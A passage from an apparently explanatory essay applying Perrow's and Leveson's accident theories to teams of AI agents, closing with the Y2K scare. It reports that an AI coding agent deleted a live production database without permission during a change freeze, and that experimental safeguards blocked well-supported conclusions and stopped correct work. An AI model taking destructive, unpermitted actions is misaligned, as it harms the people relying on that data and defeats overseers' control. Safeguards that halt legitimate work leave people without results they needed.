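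The incident reports provide a clearer example of a safeguard causing trouble. An early version of the repair required evidence for each conclusion but also blocked well-supported conclusions, which left reports unfinished. Maat's circuit breaker similarly stopped correct work because it kept a record of old failures. Perrow would have expected both problems, but a revised evidence check let the agents finish all 20 reports without blaming the supplier. This supports Leveson's view that design can remove a bad interaction as well as create one.

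All of this evidence is experimental. Li and colleagues cite a production incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database without permission during a freeze on changes. The incident involved one agent, so it is weak evidence about how agents in a team interact, and locking the database during the freeze would have prevented the deletion.

How far an accident in one company's agents could spread to others is a separate question. Many people feared a chain of computer failures at the start of 2000. Some systems did fail, including cash machines and power plants, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow took this as a sign that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought, though he also credited the extensive repairs companies had made beforehand.
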